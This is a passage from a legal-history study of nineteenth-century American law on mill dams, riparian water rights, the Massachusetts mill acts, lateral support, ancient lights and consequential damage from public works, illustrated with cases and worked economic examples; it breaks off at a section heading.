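Vermont adopted the New York rule in January 1827, in *Martin v. Bigelow*. Bigelow, who owned an older sawmill, had broken the waste gate of a newer dam upstream. The trial judge told the jury that Bigelow owed nothing for the gate if his mill came first and the new dam had damaged his business. The state's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Hutchinson complained that he had seen no old case in which the only injury came from prudent use of the water by machinery suited to the stream. The English precedents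 all seemed to involve diversion or visible waste, while *Platt* was directly on point. He also argued that people living nearby, as well as mill owners, had an interest in several mills operating along a stream.

Chief Justice Skinner, who had presided at the first trial, joined in overturning his own instruction. He said that he had given the jury the common-law rule, but that Vermont's statute adopting the common law let the court decide whether the rule suited local conditions. In New York, by contrast, Thompson had presented *Platt* as an application of existing principles. The Vermont judges declined to say whether Bigelow would have won if his mill had been there for more than fifteen years before Martin's.

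### Where being first still counted

Massachusetts moved in the opposite direction. According to Rose, its courts gave increasing weight to whoever had spent money on the stream first. In *Weston v. Alden* (1811), they let an upstream farmer keep irrigation ditches that took some of a downstream neighbor's water. In 1816, another irrigator relied on that case against a mill and lost. Chief Judge Parker explained that the neighbor in *Weston* had merely enjoyed the stream's natural benefit "without any labor or expense of his own", whereas the mill owner had built a dam. In *Hatch v. Dwight* (1821), Parker stated the general rule that the first owner to build a dam and mill could keep enough water to work it, even if this made the sites above and below useless.

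Most of the Massachusetts disputes involved backwater. A new dam downstream raised the water around an older mill's wheel, and the older mill's owner complained. Rose thinks this explains the difference from New York. Two neighbors can bargain over a backwater problem, so a firm rule in favor of the first mill does little harm. An upstream dam that interrupts the flow may affect every owner down to the sea, and they could hardly all negotiate, so courts preferred a flexible rule that gave each of them a share. She notes that in 1828 New York's own Chancery Court used a firm rule in a backwater case, ordering a dam owner who had raised the water above its natural level at the boundary to lower the dam or pay.

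Her account fits the broad pattern well but the individual New York disputes less well. Palmer and Mulligan, 200 yards apart, were neighbors who could have bargained with each other, and so were Platt and the owners upstream. Disputes over water also differ from disputes over fall in a simpler, physical way, because two mills can use the same water one after the other but cannot both use the same foot of fall. A court can ask two owners to share a delayed stream, but when a new dam floods an older wheel, the court may have to choose between them. In *Cary v. Daniels* (1844), the Massachusetts court endorsed reasonable use but still gave the fall to whoever used it first.

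### Story's opinion in Tyler v. Wilkinson

By 1827 a lawyer could find an American case to support natural flow, prior use or reasonable sharing. Joseph Story, a U.S. Supreme Court justice who also heard federal circuit court cases in New England, tried to state one set of principles in *Tyler v. Wilkinson* (1827), a case in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Rhode Island.

The case came from Pawtucket, where the river formed the boundary between Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Mill owners had maintained a dam across the lower falls since 1718. Sergeant's Trench, a channel dug around 1714 to let fish pass, left the river above this dam and rejoined it below. The fish did not use it, so from about 1730 people built mills on it. In 1792 another group of owners built a second dam across the river about 110 yards above the first, and both the upper mills and the trench then drew water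 from the pond behind it.

Some of the owners at the lower dam sued. They claimed that the trench mills could have only the water left over after the lower mills, including any built in the future, had taken what they wanted. They also accused the trench owners of taking more water than before. In 1796 several of the owners had agreed to let two arbitrators fix the trench's share by setting the height of a gate. One arbitrator owned property on the trench and the other on the lower dam. In dry weather, one wanted to raise the gate an inch and three quarters and the other two and a half inches, and they never agreed.

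Before turning to these facts, Story set out the general law, starting with what sounds like the natural-flow rule. Every riparian owner has a right to the water in its natural current "without diminution or obstruction", so no owner may reduce the amount that reaches those downstream or push water back on those upstream. A few sentences later, however, Story wrote that he did not mean to forbid all diminution or obstruction, because this "would be to deny any valuable use" of the river. Since the right was common to all the owners, the law must allow each a reasonable use.

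The two statements are compatible if the owners share the natural flow and each may make reasonable use of it. All owners have equal rights. Each may slow, speed up or slightly reduce the stream where its general use requires this, and wrongs the others only when the change is "positively and sensibly injurious" to the value of the common right.

Under Story's opinion, a judge could still decide a hard case either way. In the example of Ames and Burt, Ames holds back the brook each night, which leaves Burt's newer mill dry each morning. If neither has been there long enough to claim by prescription, Burt can argue that an idle mill is a sensible injury, and that Story made injury to the other owners the "true test". Ames can reply that no mill could work on so small a brook without a pond, so some delay is indispensable. Ames would probably win under *Platt*, as long as he stored no more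 water than his machinery needed.

Story did little to resolve such conflicts among the precedents. He said he would not try to reconcile all their statements, and he listed *Merritt v. Parker*, *Palmer*, *Platt* and *Merritt v. Brinkerhoff* together as support for his principles. Yet in *Merritt v. Parker* Kinsey had protected the first dam owner whether or not he suffered any harm, while in *Platt* Thompson had refused to protect a first dam owner whose mill stood idle for three days.

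Story was clearer about priority, holding that being first to use the water did not by itself give an exclusive right. Anyone who claimed more than the common share had to prove either a grant from the affected owners or twenty years of exclusive, uninterrupted use. The trench owners therefore had to justify their diversion, and they did so by showing long use. The lower owners then had to prove that they took precedence over the trench in dry seasons, but Story found their evidence too contradictory. He added that people who invest in valuable mills are unlikely to have agreed that a neighbor could cut off the water whenever he chose.

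The trench owners kept the amount of water that had customarily flowed to them before 1796, and all the owners would share the shortage in a drought. Story granted the lower owners an injunction to stop the trench owners from taking more than that amount, and sent the case to a court officer to determine the quantity. The trench owners could not claim the river's surplus by using it first, because it belonged to all the riparian owners, including those who had not yet used it. A rule of prior use would have denied that right to an owner with no mill.

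Lauer (1963) observes in *The Common Law Background of the Riparian Doctrine* that the case was decided on prescription and the agreement of 1796. Story could have reached the same result without defining reasonable use, but his general passage on it is what later courts quoted.

### Kent's Commentaries

Kent had left the bench by then, and in 1828 he published the third volume of his *Commentaries*, which cited Story's opinion. In the passage that Lauer quotes, Kent wrote that an owner must use the water "in a reasonable manner" and not so as to "destroy, or render useless, or materially diminish, or affect" its use by owners downstream. The *Commentaries* went through more than a dozen editions during the century, so lawyers could find the rule of *Tyler v. Wilkinson* there without seeing the report of the case. When an English court adopted reasonable use in 1851, it cited both Kent and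 Story.

Lauer believes that the two men combined English precedents with ideas from French civil law, especially the Napoleonic Code, which Kent cited. Rose thinks that Kent indirectly borrowed the rule from New York's own river cases. The wording of those cases supports her. *Merritt v. Brinkerhoff* had already made the owner of an upper mill liable if he left the mills below "useless and unproductive", and Kent's dissent in *Palmer* had distinguished unavoidable losses from material ones more than twenty years earlier.

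Kent's formula was as flexible as Story's. If "materially" applies only to "diminish", an upstream owner cannot lawfully affect the lower owner's use at all. If it also applies to "affect", small effects are lawful, and a judge or jury must decide what counts as small. Kent also repeated the older language about every owner's right to the stream as it was accustomed to run, so a court could quote him to support a very strict decision.

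In the New York Supreme Court's *Arnold v. Foot* (1834), Foot had a spring on his land and plowed furrows to spread its water over his meadow, which left none for Arnold's land below. Chief Justice Savage quoted a long passage from Kent and a sentence from Story, and ruled for Arnold. Foot could take what his family and cattle needed, but he could not water his meadow if this deprived Arnold of reasonable use of the stream. In the same period, other state courts cited the New York Supreme Court's *Platt v. Johnson & Root*, including those of New Hampshire in 1830, South Carolina in 1835 and Georgia in 1848. A mill owner who wanted to hold back a stream and a landowner who wanted it to keep running could thus both rely on New York law.

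## The mill acts applied to factories, 1814 to 1860

A Massachusetts farmer whose meadow lay under a mill pond had fewer legal arguments available than the mill owners of New York, because a statute governed his case. The act of 1795 let the owner of a water mill flood other people's land and pay yearly damages. It left some doubt about whether the farmer had to accept those terms or could still sue as before. In 1814 the state's highest court ruled that he had to accept them. Textile and iron companies then used the act, which descended from a colonial law for mills that served their towns.

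### One remedy in place of several

In *Stowell v. Flagg* (1814), Abel Stowell sued Samuel Flagg at common law for flooding his land with a mill dam, and the jury found for Stowell. Flagg objected that Stowell should have filed a complaint under the mill act. Chief Justice Parker agreed, and Stowell recovered nothing. Parker had no doubt that Stowell would otherwise have had a good common-law claim under the *sic utere* maxim. But such a suit required a wrongful act, and the legislature had made the flooding lawful.

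Stowell's lawyers had a reasonable argument from the wording of the act. A jury's verdict on a complaint, once recorded, would bar other suits for the same damage, which seemed to leave the ordinary suit open until then. Parker replied that only the landowner could start the new procedure, so a hostile neighbor could decline to use it and keep suing, which the legislature had wanted to prevent. Another clause exposed a mill owner to an ordinary suit if he refused to give security for the yearly payments, and that clause would have been pointless if every landowner could bring such a suit anyway. Parker also rejected the objection that a legislature cannot deprive a citizen of his remedy, because he thought it could substitute one procedure for another, just as it could change the form of a lawsuit for assault.

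The ruling greatly weakened the flooded owner's bargaining position. He could no longer threaten repeated lawsuits, in which juries might punish a defendant who had already lost once, and he could not break the dam. In *Boston & Roxbury Mill Corp. v. Newman* (1832), Justice Putnam explained that the acts protected a mill dam from removal as a nuisance, and noted that an old provincial statute had required anyone who damaged one to pay triple damages.

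Above all, farmers lost the power to refuse to have their land flooded. Without the acts, as Justice Colt later wrote in *Brigham v. Wheeler* (1866), a mill was safe only if its owner had good title to all the land that the pond might cover. A builder therefore had to buy that land or its owners' consent. After *Stowell*, he needed only to own a site for the dam and have enough money to pay the damages juries awarded.

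Parker disliked the result. He thought the legislature had "incautiously copied" the act from colonial statutes, written when mills were scarce and worth far more relative to farmland. But he considered changing the act a matter for the legislature.

Landowners who did not file a complaint could lose even the yearly payment. An act of 1825 limited claims to the two years before the complaint. In *Williams v. Nelson* (1839), Nelson's mill had flooded the land for more than forty years, and neither Williams nor the previous owners had asked for money. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that twenty years of flooding without payment or any claim for it was evidence of a right to flood for free. He reasoned that an earlier owner might have accepted a settlement and that the proof might since have disappeared.

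The Supreme Court of Maine had decided the opposite under a nearly identical statute. Since the act already made the dam lawful, the Maine judges did not think the dam's continued existence proved any further agreement. Their view fits *Stowell* better, because prescription normally works against an owner who tolerates a wrong for too long, and *Stowell* had held that flooding under the act was not a wrong.

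### Woolen companies and distant reservoirs

Before 1824, the complaint procedure covered only land above a mill dam, where the pond backed up. A large factory might also need a reservoir far upstream to store water until the machinery needed it. The released water could flood meadows below the reservoir, perhaps at irregular times. In 1824 the legislature extended the procedure to land below a dam.

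Three years later, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Wolcott Woollen Manufacturing Co. v. Upham* (1827). The company's reservoir dam stood several miles above its mill. Because the company was suing and Jacob Upham had a good defense at common law, he had probably damaged or opened the dam to stop it from flooding his land. The court ruled for the company, holding that a dam serving a mill was a mill dam even at that distance and that the act of 1824 plainly covered the flooding.

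Upham's side objected that no jury could assess such damage in advance, because it depended on when the company chose to open its gates. The court admitted the difficulty but thought jurors could estimate from the damage already done, and either side could ask for a new figure later. The jury could also forbid flooding during the haymaking season. The judges seemed to like the policy no more than Parker had. They wrote that the legislature had always favored mills and that this favor continued "though the reasons for it may have ceased".

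*Wolcott* extended the mill acts to people who had no dealings with the mill, such as a farmer several miles from a woolen factory whose land might be flooded without any benefit to him. *The Law of Water Privileges* asked why a reservoir allowed several miles from a factory could not also be twenty or fifty miles away. It also asked what would happen to anyone who later built a mill between the reservoir and the factory, since the factory's water needs might flood that mill one day and leave it idle the next.

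The court did not explain in *Wolcott* why a woolen company deserved the same help as a gristmill. Apparently the broad wording of the 1795 act was enough. Putnam gave a fuller answer five years later in *Newman*, which concerned a special charter rather than the mill acts. The legislature had authorized a company to dam a tidal inlet beside Boston and divide it into two basins. The tide filled one, the company kept the other nearly empty, and water running from the first into the second drove the mills. James Newman owned mudflats in the empty basin and could not fill them in and build on them. He argued that the company was a private business with no claim on his land.

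Newman conceded that the toll road along the top of the dam served the public, because anyone who paid could travel on it, but nobody had a similar right to use a factory. Putnam answered that the public benefited anyway, because factories brought work close to people's homes, needed labor, and often did more for the workers than for the owners. A miller had no legal duty to grind a customer's corn either, but Putnam asked who had ever heard of one refusing. He called the arrangement "at most" a forced sale and added that without it "the will or caprice of an individual" could defeat the most useful projects. He also regretted that the scheme had not made money for its investors. The company won its legal costs and one dollar in damages, the amount the parties had agreed on.

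Employment is a public benefit, but almost any business can offer it. If jobs were reason enough to override a landowner's refusal, it seems every factory would qualify. The lead smelter in Blackstone's example presumably employed people too, and Blackstone would still have made it move.

### Shaw's theory of the acts

Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts from 1830 to 1860, developed the most influential defense of the mill acts, largely in cases that the mill owner lost. *Wolcott* had greatly extended the acts. In three later decisions, Shaw refused to extend them further but explained why they were legitimate within their limits.

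In *Fiske v. Framingham Manufacturing Co.* (1832), Moses Fiske sued a company that had flooded his meadow through an artificial channel. He had agreed by contract to let the company cut the channel from a pond into his land, but he complained that the company released more water than the contract allowed and spoiled his hay. The trial judge dismissed the suit because Fiske had not used the mill acts' complaint procedure. Shaw sent the case back for trial, holding that the acts applied only to natural streams and did not let anyone lead water into a neighbor's land by canal. Fiske still had to prove that the company had exceeded its rights under the contract.

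Shaw gave two justifications for the acts. The first was the community's interest in mills. The second was that a mill site was often useless without a power to flood, because even an owner with room for a pond might be unable to raise the water without flooding someone else's land. The two owners could not both enjoy their full rights, and the legislature had decided that the owner of the flooded land should give way and be paid for his actual loss.

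In *Bates v. Weymouth Iron Co.* (1851), the company had a rolling mill on the Back River and, farther down, a pond that supplied a gristmill, a forge and a nail factory. To get more water to this pond, it dammed a nearby brook, creating a reservoir that flooded Josiah Bates's land. The brook alone supplied so little water that, in a test one February, it took a week to fill the reservoir. The company used the reservoir mainly to hold water that had passed through the rolling mill and then crossed the river in an aqueduct. Shaw held that the acts let an owner raise the water of a stream but not bring in water from a different one. Bates could therefore sue at common law, and he recovered damages under the parties' agreement.

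The acts also did not protect Curtis Stickney, who had dammed a tidal creek and kept Robert Murdock's land and buildings from draining at low tide. In *Murdock v. Stickney* (1851), Shaw held that the acts did not cover tide mills. He pointed out that the sea, not the dam, raises the water at a tide mill, and that the provisions for a jury to limit the height of a pond or order the gates opened for the hay season made no sense there.

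Shaw stated his theory most clearly in *Murdock*. He denied that the acts used eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. In his view, the mill owner took nothing. The legislature had authorized him to build a dam on his own land, and if water then spread over a neighbor's meadow, it did so by a law of nature and perhaps against the mill owner's wishes. The legislature had only decided that the neighbor must accept money for the harm and could not make the mill owner pull down the dam. In *Bates*, Shaw described the acts as a way of "regulating the rights of proprietors" along a single stream for their common benefit.

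The classification mattered because a taking had to serve a public use, and people could reasonably dispute whether a nail factory did. Putnam, however, had written in *Newman* that depriving an owner of the beneficial use of his land was a taking, and that this was "very clear in the case of flowing". Shaw himself did not sound entirely confident. He remarked in *Murdock* that it was too late to ask whether such laws intruded too far on private rights, since Massachusetts had had them for a century and a half.

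Shaw's best evidence that nobody had taken the meadow was that its owner could still build a dike to keep the water out. Few farmers could have afforded to embank a long stretch of stream for the sake of some hay, but the right to do so mattered in *Storm v. Manchaug Co.* (1866). Storm had begun to raise a dam, and the company that owned the land above dug a canal to keep the higher water off. Justice Hoar relied on Shaw's point, and the court allowed the canal as long as the company did not drain the existing pond. An owner had no duty to keep his land suitable for someone else's pond until the water arrived. After that he had much less freedom. In an earlier case, the court had held a landowner liable for drawing off a mill pond through a canal on his own ground.

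In *Assembly, Public Use, and Reciprocity-of-Advantage Regulation* (2025), the legal scholar Claeys thinks Shaw's approach was sound. He compares the mill acts to laws that require the owners of an oil field to drill jointly because separate wells would waste the oil. Such laws rearrange property rights for the benefit of the people whose rights they change. Claeys would allow them only where the owners cannot solve the problem themselves and each owner benefits.

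The comparison works well for two owners of mill sites, since either might want to flood the other, but less well for the owner of a flat meadow, who has no fall of water to develop and will never need to flood anyone. Claeys also thinks that when a transfer requires payment to be fair, the payment should reflect the owner's share of the value that the combined property produces. The Massachusetts act paid the farmer only for his loss, not for any share of the waterpower's value.

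The acts also treated mills much better than farms, protecting existing mills with a property rule but farmland with only a liability rule. A new dam could not injure an existing mill upstream or downstream. In *Brigham v. Wheeler*, the owner of a new dam argued that he could back water onto an older mill's wheels and pay assessed damages, as he could have done with a meadow. Colt rejected this as a "marked invasion of private right".

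A mill kept this protection even while temporarily idle. In *French v. Braintree Manufacturing Co.* (1839), Shaw held that a mill's owner had no duty to keep it running and would normally lose the privilege only by abandoning it or leaving it unused for about twenty years. Judges and legislators also disagreed about when the protection began. According to Hoar, an upstream owner who had started building a mill was at first protected from a new dam downstream. The wording of the revised statutes of 1836 limited this protection to finished mills, perhaps by accident, and the legislature restored the old rule in 1841.

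### What contemporaries objected to

An editor who later annotated Parker's opinion in *Stowell* argued that the legislature had done more than replace one remedy with another. In his view, the act gave the mill owner a permanent right over another person's land, which could leave the landowner with almost nothing. He thought great public necessity might justify this for a gristmill and perhaps a sawmill, but that legislators and judges had kept enlarging the privilege until mill owners could take private property for private purposes.

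*The Law of Water Privileges*, a review of Joseph Angell's treatise on watercourses, was angrier. The reviewer reported that small farmers in Massachusetts often felt oppressed by the law and asked whether it was constitutional. He objected that no one could seize a neighbor's goods by offering their full value, or plow his neglected field, yet a manufacturer could flood the land a man's father had farmed, and even the family graves. In return the farmer got an annuity "estimated by strangers". The reviewer also rejected Parker's comparison with assault, arguing that a legislature might change the form of a lawsuit for a beating but could not authorize the beating beforehand.

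The review called manufacturing essential to the eastern and middle states and proposed to leave existing mills alone. But it pointed out that manufacturing flourished in England and in several American states without such laws, and argued that new factories should buy land as farmers and mechanics had to. It was willing to accept slower growth in manufacturing if that was the result.

The legislature adopted part of the milder reform the review suggested. By 1839, as Shaw noted in *Williams v. Nelson*, a landowner could recover a single sum for permanent flooding instead of yearly damages. Massachusetts still has a mill statute, *Chapter 253*, which lets the plaintiff choose a lump sum.

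### The price of a flooded meadow

A lump sum made compensation more convenient but did not change the farmer's share of the waterpower's value. Suppose a meadow is worth $40 a year to its owner, and flooding it would be worth $400 a year to a woolen mill. If the farmer can refuse, he can bargain for part of the $360 difference, and with an even split the mill pays him $220 a year. Under the act, a jury that values the meadow correctly awards him $40 a year.

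| Each year | Farmer can refuse (even split) | Mill act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mill pays farmer | $220 | $40 |
| Farmer's gain over keeping the meadow | $180 | $0 |
| Mill's gain after paying | $180 | $360 |

The mill floods the meadow with or without the act, but the act shifts $180 a year from the farmer to the mill owner. At 6 percent interest, that annual amount is worth $3,000 as a lump sum, while the meadow itself is worth about $667.

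The even split is an assumption, and the mill's alternatives could greatly change the payment. If the mill could get the same power elsewhere for an extra $150 a year, it would never pay the farmer more than $150. An even split would then give him $95, and the act would save the mill $55 a year. The mill might not keep all of this saving. The economist Wahl (2002) notes in *Twice-Told Tales* that competition among producers tends to pass such savings on to customers, in this case through cheaper cloth. But good waterfalls were scarce, so some of the gain probably went to whoever owned the land under the mill.

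The case for the act is stronger when a pond covers several farms. Suppose a pond would earn the mill $400 a year but flood five meadows, each worth $40 a year to a different owner. If each owner holds out for $100, the mill would have to pay $500 and the project fails, even though any total between $200 and $400 would leave everyone better off. The act sets the total at $200, and the mill gets built. Putnam had this danger in mind when he warned about caprice. But the act also applied to a mill with only one neighbor, where the two could have bargained. Claeys adds that an owner is not being obstinate merely because he prefers to keep his land for his own purposes.

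Wahl also argues that the act helped landowners by sparing them, like the mill owners, the cost of repeated lawsuits, and by making payment much more certain. She compares it to workers' compensation, under which injured employees give up the chance of a large court award for a smaller, dependable one. She was replying to the legal historian Morton Horwitz, who had described the act as forcing landowners to lend money to mill owners. Wahl concedes that juries may have left out interest on the first year's damage. On a $40 loss at 6 percent, that would be $2.40.

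The comparison with workers' compensation has some force, because a small farmer could hardly have afforded to sue a woolen company every year. But the threat of repeated suits might also have induced the company to offer him more than $40. Payment was also not automatic, and if the farmer in the example waited five years to file his complaint, he would lose $120 because of the two-year limit.

Wahl thinks that whether mill owners gained overall depends on how closely juries' awards matched the real losses. *The Law of Water Privileges* complained that awards were inadequate, but it also tried to persuade manufacturers that buying the land would suit them better, because interest on the price would often be less than the yearly damages. At 6 percent, for example, interest on a $500 meadow would be $30 a year, less than a yearly award of $40. The book was advocating a reform and may have been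 biased, but if the claim was right, some juries were awarding farmers more each year than the interest on their land's market value.

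## Losses left uncompensated: digging, light, streets and railroads, 1815 to 1872

The Massachusetts mill act took away a farmer's power to keep water off his meadow, but the mill owner had to pay him. People whose houses stood beside a deep excavation or a newly leveled street often got nothing. Between 1815 and 1850, judges in several states let builders, cities and railroads cause neighbors serious losses without paying, provided the work was lawful and reasonably careful. In disputes between private neighbors, judges could often cite old English law to support this rule. They went further for public works, and around 1870 other judges and the drafters of state constitutions began to resist.

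### A house on Beacon Hill

In 1802 Thurston bought a lot at the top of Beacon Hill in Boston. Two years later he built a brick house there, with its rear wall two feet from the boundary and its foundation 15 feet deep. The town owned the land next door until 1811, when the defendants bought it and began to dig away the hill and cart off the gravel. Thurston warned them that his house was in danger. They stayed five or six feet from the boundary but dug down 45 feet, and the slope collapsed, exposing part of his foundation. He moved his family out and took the house down to save the materials.

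In *Thurston v. Hancock* (1815), the court let Thurston recover for the soil he had lost but not for his house. Parker reasoned that the *sic utere* maxim protects only rights that a neighbor already has. Every owner has a right to the natural support of his soil, so anyone who digs too near the boundary must pay if the earth next door falls in. But an owner cannot increase his neighbor's duty by putting a building on the edge. Thurston's house had stood for less than ten years, too short a time to gain any right by prescription. Parker thought Thurston should have foreseen the digging and either made an agreement with the town or built farther back.

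The soil was usually worth much less than the building. In *Gilmore v. Driscoll* (1877), a similar Massachusetts case, Gray awarded a landowner $95 for her soil and nothing for her fences and shrubbery. A person in Thurston's position could avoid the loss only by buying his neighbor's promise not to dig, preferably before he built, because once the house was up the neighbor could demand almost its full value for that promise.

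Gray wrote that the most authoritative English writer before the Revolution had already drawn the same line as Parker, allowing a suit when land fell into a neighbor's pit but not when a newly built house did. Parker therefore did not invent this rule to help developers.

An editor who annotated Parker's opinion still thought the decision was wrong. He traced one of its English precedents through the old reports and concluded that the judges in that case had never decided the point. He also argued that undermining a neighbor's house does it actual harm, while blocking its window ends an advantage the householder had only because the next lot was empty. He would have let a jury decide whether digging 44 feet down was a normal use of land in a city like Boston.

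His criticism is strongest if the hill would have collapsed even with no house on it, and Gray admitted that it might well have. In that case the diggers had violated a right that Parker recognized, and the ruined house was a consequence. English courts later awarded damages for buildings in such cases, but Massachusetts refused to follow them. Gray thought it would be "unjustifiable and mischievous" to change a rule that landowners had relied on for sixty years. Massachusetts homeowners therefore had less protection than English ones, although they could still recover for a building if the digger had been careless.

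### Daylight in a growing village

English law protected a house's daylight once its windows had received it for about twenty years. New York rejected this rule in *Parker v. Foote* (1838). According to Quimbee's case summary, Foote owned two lots in the village of Clinton and sold one in 1808 to Joseph Stebbins, who built a house with windows overlooking the other. In 1832 Foote put up a store in the alley between the lots and blocked the light. The windows had by then received light for twenty-four years, and the trial judge ruled against Foote, but the New York Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

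Justice Bronson objected to how English judges applied prescription to windows. He argued that a landowner who lets a neighbor cross his field or back water onto it for twenty years could have sued at any time, so his silence suggests that he agreed. But a window does nothing to the land next door, so its owner cannot sue and can protect himself only by putting up a wall. His silence is therefore not evidence that he agreed. A later court quoted this argument at length, in a passage reproduced in Chest of Books' *Incorporeal Interests In Land Part 14*.

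Bronson also had a practical reason: he thought the English rule might do well enough in England but would cause great mischief in America's growing cities and villages. Under that rule, an owner who left a lot empty for twenty years could lose the right to build on it, and American towns had many empty lots. The Illinois opinion in *Gerber v. Grabel* (1854) recognized this worry about vacant land, but remarked that courts that refused the English rule had tried to "cut the knot they could not untie". That criticism is unfair to Bronson's point about silence, which does not depend on whether a town is growing.

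Other states reached the same result. In Massachusetts, *Greenleaf v. Francis* (1836) allowed an owner to block a neighbor's light and even cut off the springs under his land, as long as he did not act from mere malice. In *Guest v. Reynolds* (1873), Breese rejected the English rule for Illinois as unsuited to American conditions.

Two neighbors could bargain over a window, as they could over a single flooded meadow, so the rule mainly decided who paid. Wahl uses a blocked view as an example. If the store was worth more to Foote than the daylight was to his neighbor, he would have built it under either rule, but under the English rule he would have had to buy permission first.

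Bronson's rule favored whoever built later, but it also let the owner of the house build up to the boundary without Foote's permission. The mill acts gave no comparable benefit to a farmer whose meadow was too flat for a mill.

### Streets, harbors and trains

State constitutions generally required payment for private property taken for public use but did not define "taken". Lawful public works often caused losses to owners whose land they neither took nor physically entered. Lawyers called these losses consequential damage, and most early courts held that nobody had to pay for them.

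The leading case was *Callender v. Marsh* (1823). Marsh, a surveyor of highways in Boston, lowered the street beside Callender's house. According to Scheiber's *Private Rights and Public Power* (1997), the work exposed the foundations and cut the house off from the street. Gillman, Graber and Whittington add in *American Constitutionalism* that walls crumbled. Callender sued Marsh, arguing that any law permitting such work violated the state constitution, but lost.

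Chief Justice Parker began with the statutes that gave surveyors their powers. He had held in *Stowell v. Flagg* that a statute made a mill owner's flooding lawful, and he reasoned similarly here that an official who stayed within his statutory powers did no wrong that a neighbor could sue for. The constitution did not help Callender either, because Parker thought it required compensation only for property the government had actually taken.

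Lord explained in *Burr v. Inhabitants of Leicester* (1876) that when a town lays out a highway, it gives all the soil within the highway's limits to public use. On that view, the town took nothing more when it later dug the street deeper, and any payment for the original road covered the later work. Lord wrote that nobody had ever questioned the authority of *Callender*, which may have been true in Massachusetts, but Ohio's courts had refused to follow the case.

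Parker also thought that anyone who buys a hillside lot "is presumed to foresee the changes which public necessity or convenience may require." The buyer could protect himself by offering less. This argument is reasonable for someone who buys after the rule is well known and can guess how far the city will dig. But a lower price only moves the loss to the seller and does nothing for a family that already owns its house when the city changes its plans.

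New York's courts applied similar reasoning to harbors in *Lansing v. Smith*. In 1823 the legislature authorized a long pier in the Hudson at Albany to create a sheltered basin for canal boats. Lansing owned a wharf on the riverbank, and the pier cut it off from the open river. The New York Supreme Court ruled against him in 1828, and the state's highest court agreed the next year. The judges considered his loss remote and thought that individuals had to bear such losses as a condition of living in society.

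Courts soon treated railroads the same way. Property owners in Louisville obtained an injunction against trains on Main Street, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals lifted it in *Lexington and Ohio Rail Road v. Applegate* (1839). Chief Justice Robertson wrote that the "onward spirit of the age must, to a reasonable extent, have its way". He accepted that people in an earlier age might have called a locomotive a nuisance, but only because it would have been less useful to them. Robertson thus made usefulness part of the test for whether a nuisance existed, although it had not excused Blackstone's lead smelter.

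Courts generally treated rail travel as a proper use of a street, so a company that laid track along one had not taken property from the owners beside it. A shopkeeper might find a railroad embankment in front of his door and have no claim to compensation. Brady (2018) points out in *The Damagings Clauses* that this rule encouraged companies to build in existing streets.

The New York Court of Appeals went furthest in *Radcliff's Executors v. Brooklyn* (1850). The city had cut down a street, and part of Radcliff's land slid into it. Under *Thurston*, a private neighbor would have had to pay for the soil, but Brooklyn paid nothing. Brady found that courts in several states likewise let owners enforce the right to support only against private parties, for reasons that remain unclear.

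Bronson, who wrote this opinion too, doubted that even a private neighbor should have to pay. If nobody could dig without supporting the next lot, he argued, an owner in Brooklyn would need his neighbor's consent to build, and cities could never grow. He also observed that the Erie Canal had ruined many tavern keepers and carriers, who received no compensation. Like Spencer's opinion in *Palmer v. Mulligan*, this argument treats physical damage as if it were the loss of customers, even though the tavern keepers still had their taverns and Radcliff had lost part of his land.

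Judges also defended the rule by saying that everyone benefits from better streets, including those harmed by the work. Suppose a regrading is worth $10 to each of 1,000 households and does $3,000 of damage to one of them. The town as a whole gains $7,000, but that household loses $2,990. If the town pays for the damage with an equal tax, each household contributes $3 and has a net gain of $7. The shared benefit is a good reason to compensate the household as well as to do the work. As Brady notes, cities often did the reverse, charging neighboring owners for the improvements that had damaged their property.

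A better defense of the rule is that claims would otherwise be hard to limit. A new street changes the value of hundreds of lots by small amounts, and a city that had to argue over each one might not build. This defense hardly applies when street work leaves a house without a usable door.

### Rocks, water and sand

A landowner did much better if something physically crossed the boundary. The Cohoes Company, chartered by New York, blasted a canal through its own land to carry water for power. Flying rocks knocked down the stoop of a neighbor named Hay and part of his chimney. In *Hay v. Cohoes Co.* (1849), the New York Court of Appeals made the company pay even though there was no proof that it had been careless.

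Judge Gardiner accepted that the company had a right to dig a canal, but held that Hay's right to undisturbed possession of his property was more important. If the company could not build without throwing stones at its neighbors, it had to find another method or pay for the damage. Gardiner also argued from public policy, but in the landowner's favor. He reasoned that it was better for one owner to give up a particular use of his land than for another to lose the use of his property altogether.

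The same court decided *Radcliff* a year later. In *Hay* rocks had come onto the plaintiff's land, and in *Radcliff* soil had fallen off it. Juries could apply this distinction easily, but it has little to do with how much an owner loses, since a landslide can do far more damage than a few stones.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.* (1871; full text on Justia). A canal company's dam on Wisconsin's Fox River had raised Lake Winnebago and, from 1861, flooded 640 acres of Pumpelly's land. According to his complaint, the water tore up trees, carried off hay by the ton and left sand on the fields. The state had made the dam part of a navigation improvement project but provided no payment for him. The company argued that he had suffered only consequential damage, which the state was free to inflict.

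Justice Miller rejected this. He thought it would be a "very curious and unsatisfactory result" if a government could destroy the whole value of land and owe nothing because it had not formally taken the land. He held that a taking occurs when water, earth, sand or a structure invades land and destroys or seriously impairs its usefulness. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, so Pumpelly had not yet won any money.

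Miller interpreted Wisconsin's constitution because the federal takings clause did not then bind the states. He relied heavily on Wisconsin decisions that had called flooding under the state's mill act a taking. Twenty years earlier, Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts had denied that flooding under a mill act was a taking.

*Pumpelly* did not overrule the street cases. Miller called the rule on consequential damage sound "in its proper application", though he thought some state courts had carried it too far. He limited the Court's holding to physical invasion, so Callender would still have lost, because Marsh had put nothing on his land.

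In *Eaton v. Boston, Concord and Montreal Railroad* (1872), New Hampshire's highest court held that flooding caused by a railroad's construction was a taking. The railroad had cut through a ridge that shielded Ezra Eaton's farm in Wentworth from a river. Floods then came through the gap and left sand, gravel and stones on his fields. Years earlier, Eaton had accepted $275 for the track across his own farm and signed a release, but the court held that the release did not cover damage from work on other people's land.

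Judge Smith argued that property is not the land itself but a set of rights over it, including the right to use it and to keep others out. Someone can therefore lose part of his property while keeping the title and every acre. This theory could have covered Callender's lost access to the street as well as Eaton's flooded fields, but Smith confined the decision to physical interference with the land. Most courts kept to that limit. In 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court denied payment to a steamboat company after Chicago blocked its dock and street entrance while building a tunnel. The Court distinguished *Pumpelly* and *Eaton* because both involved a physical invasion of the land.

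### "Taken or damaged"

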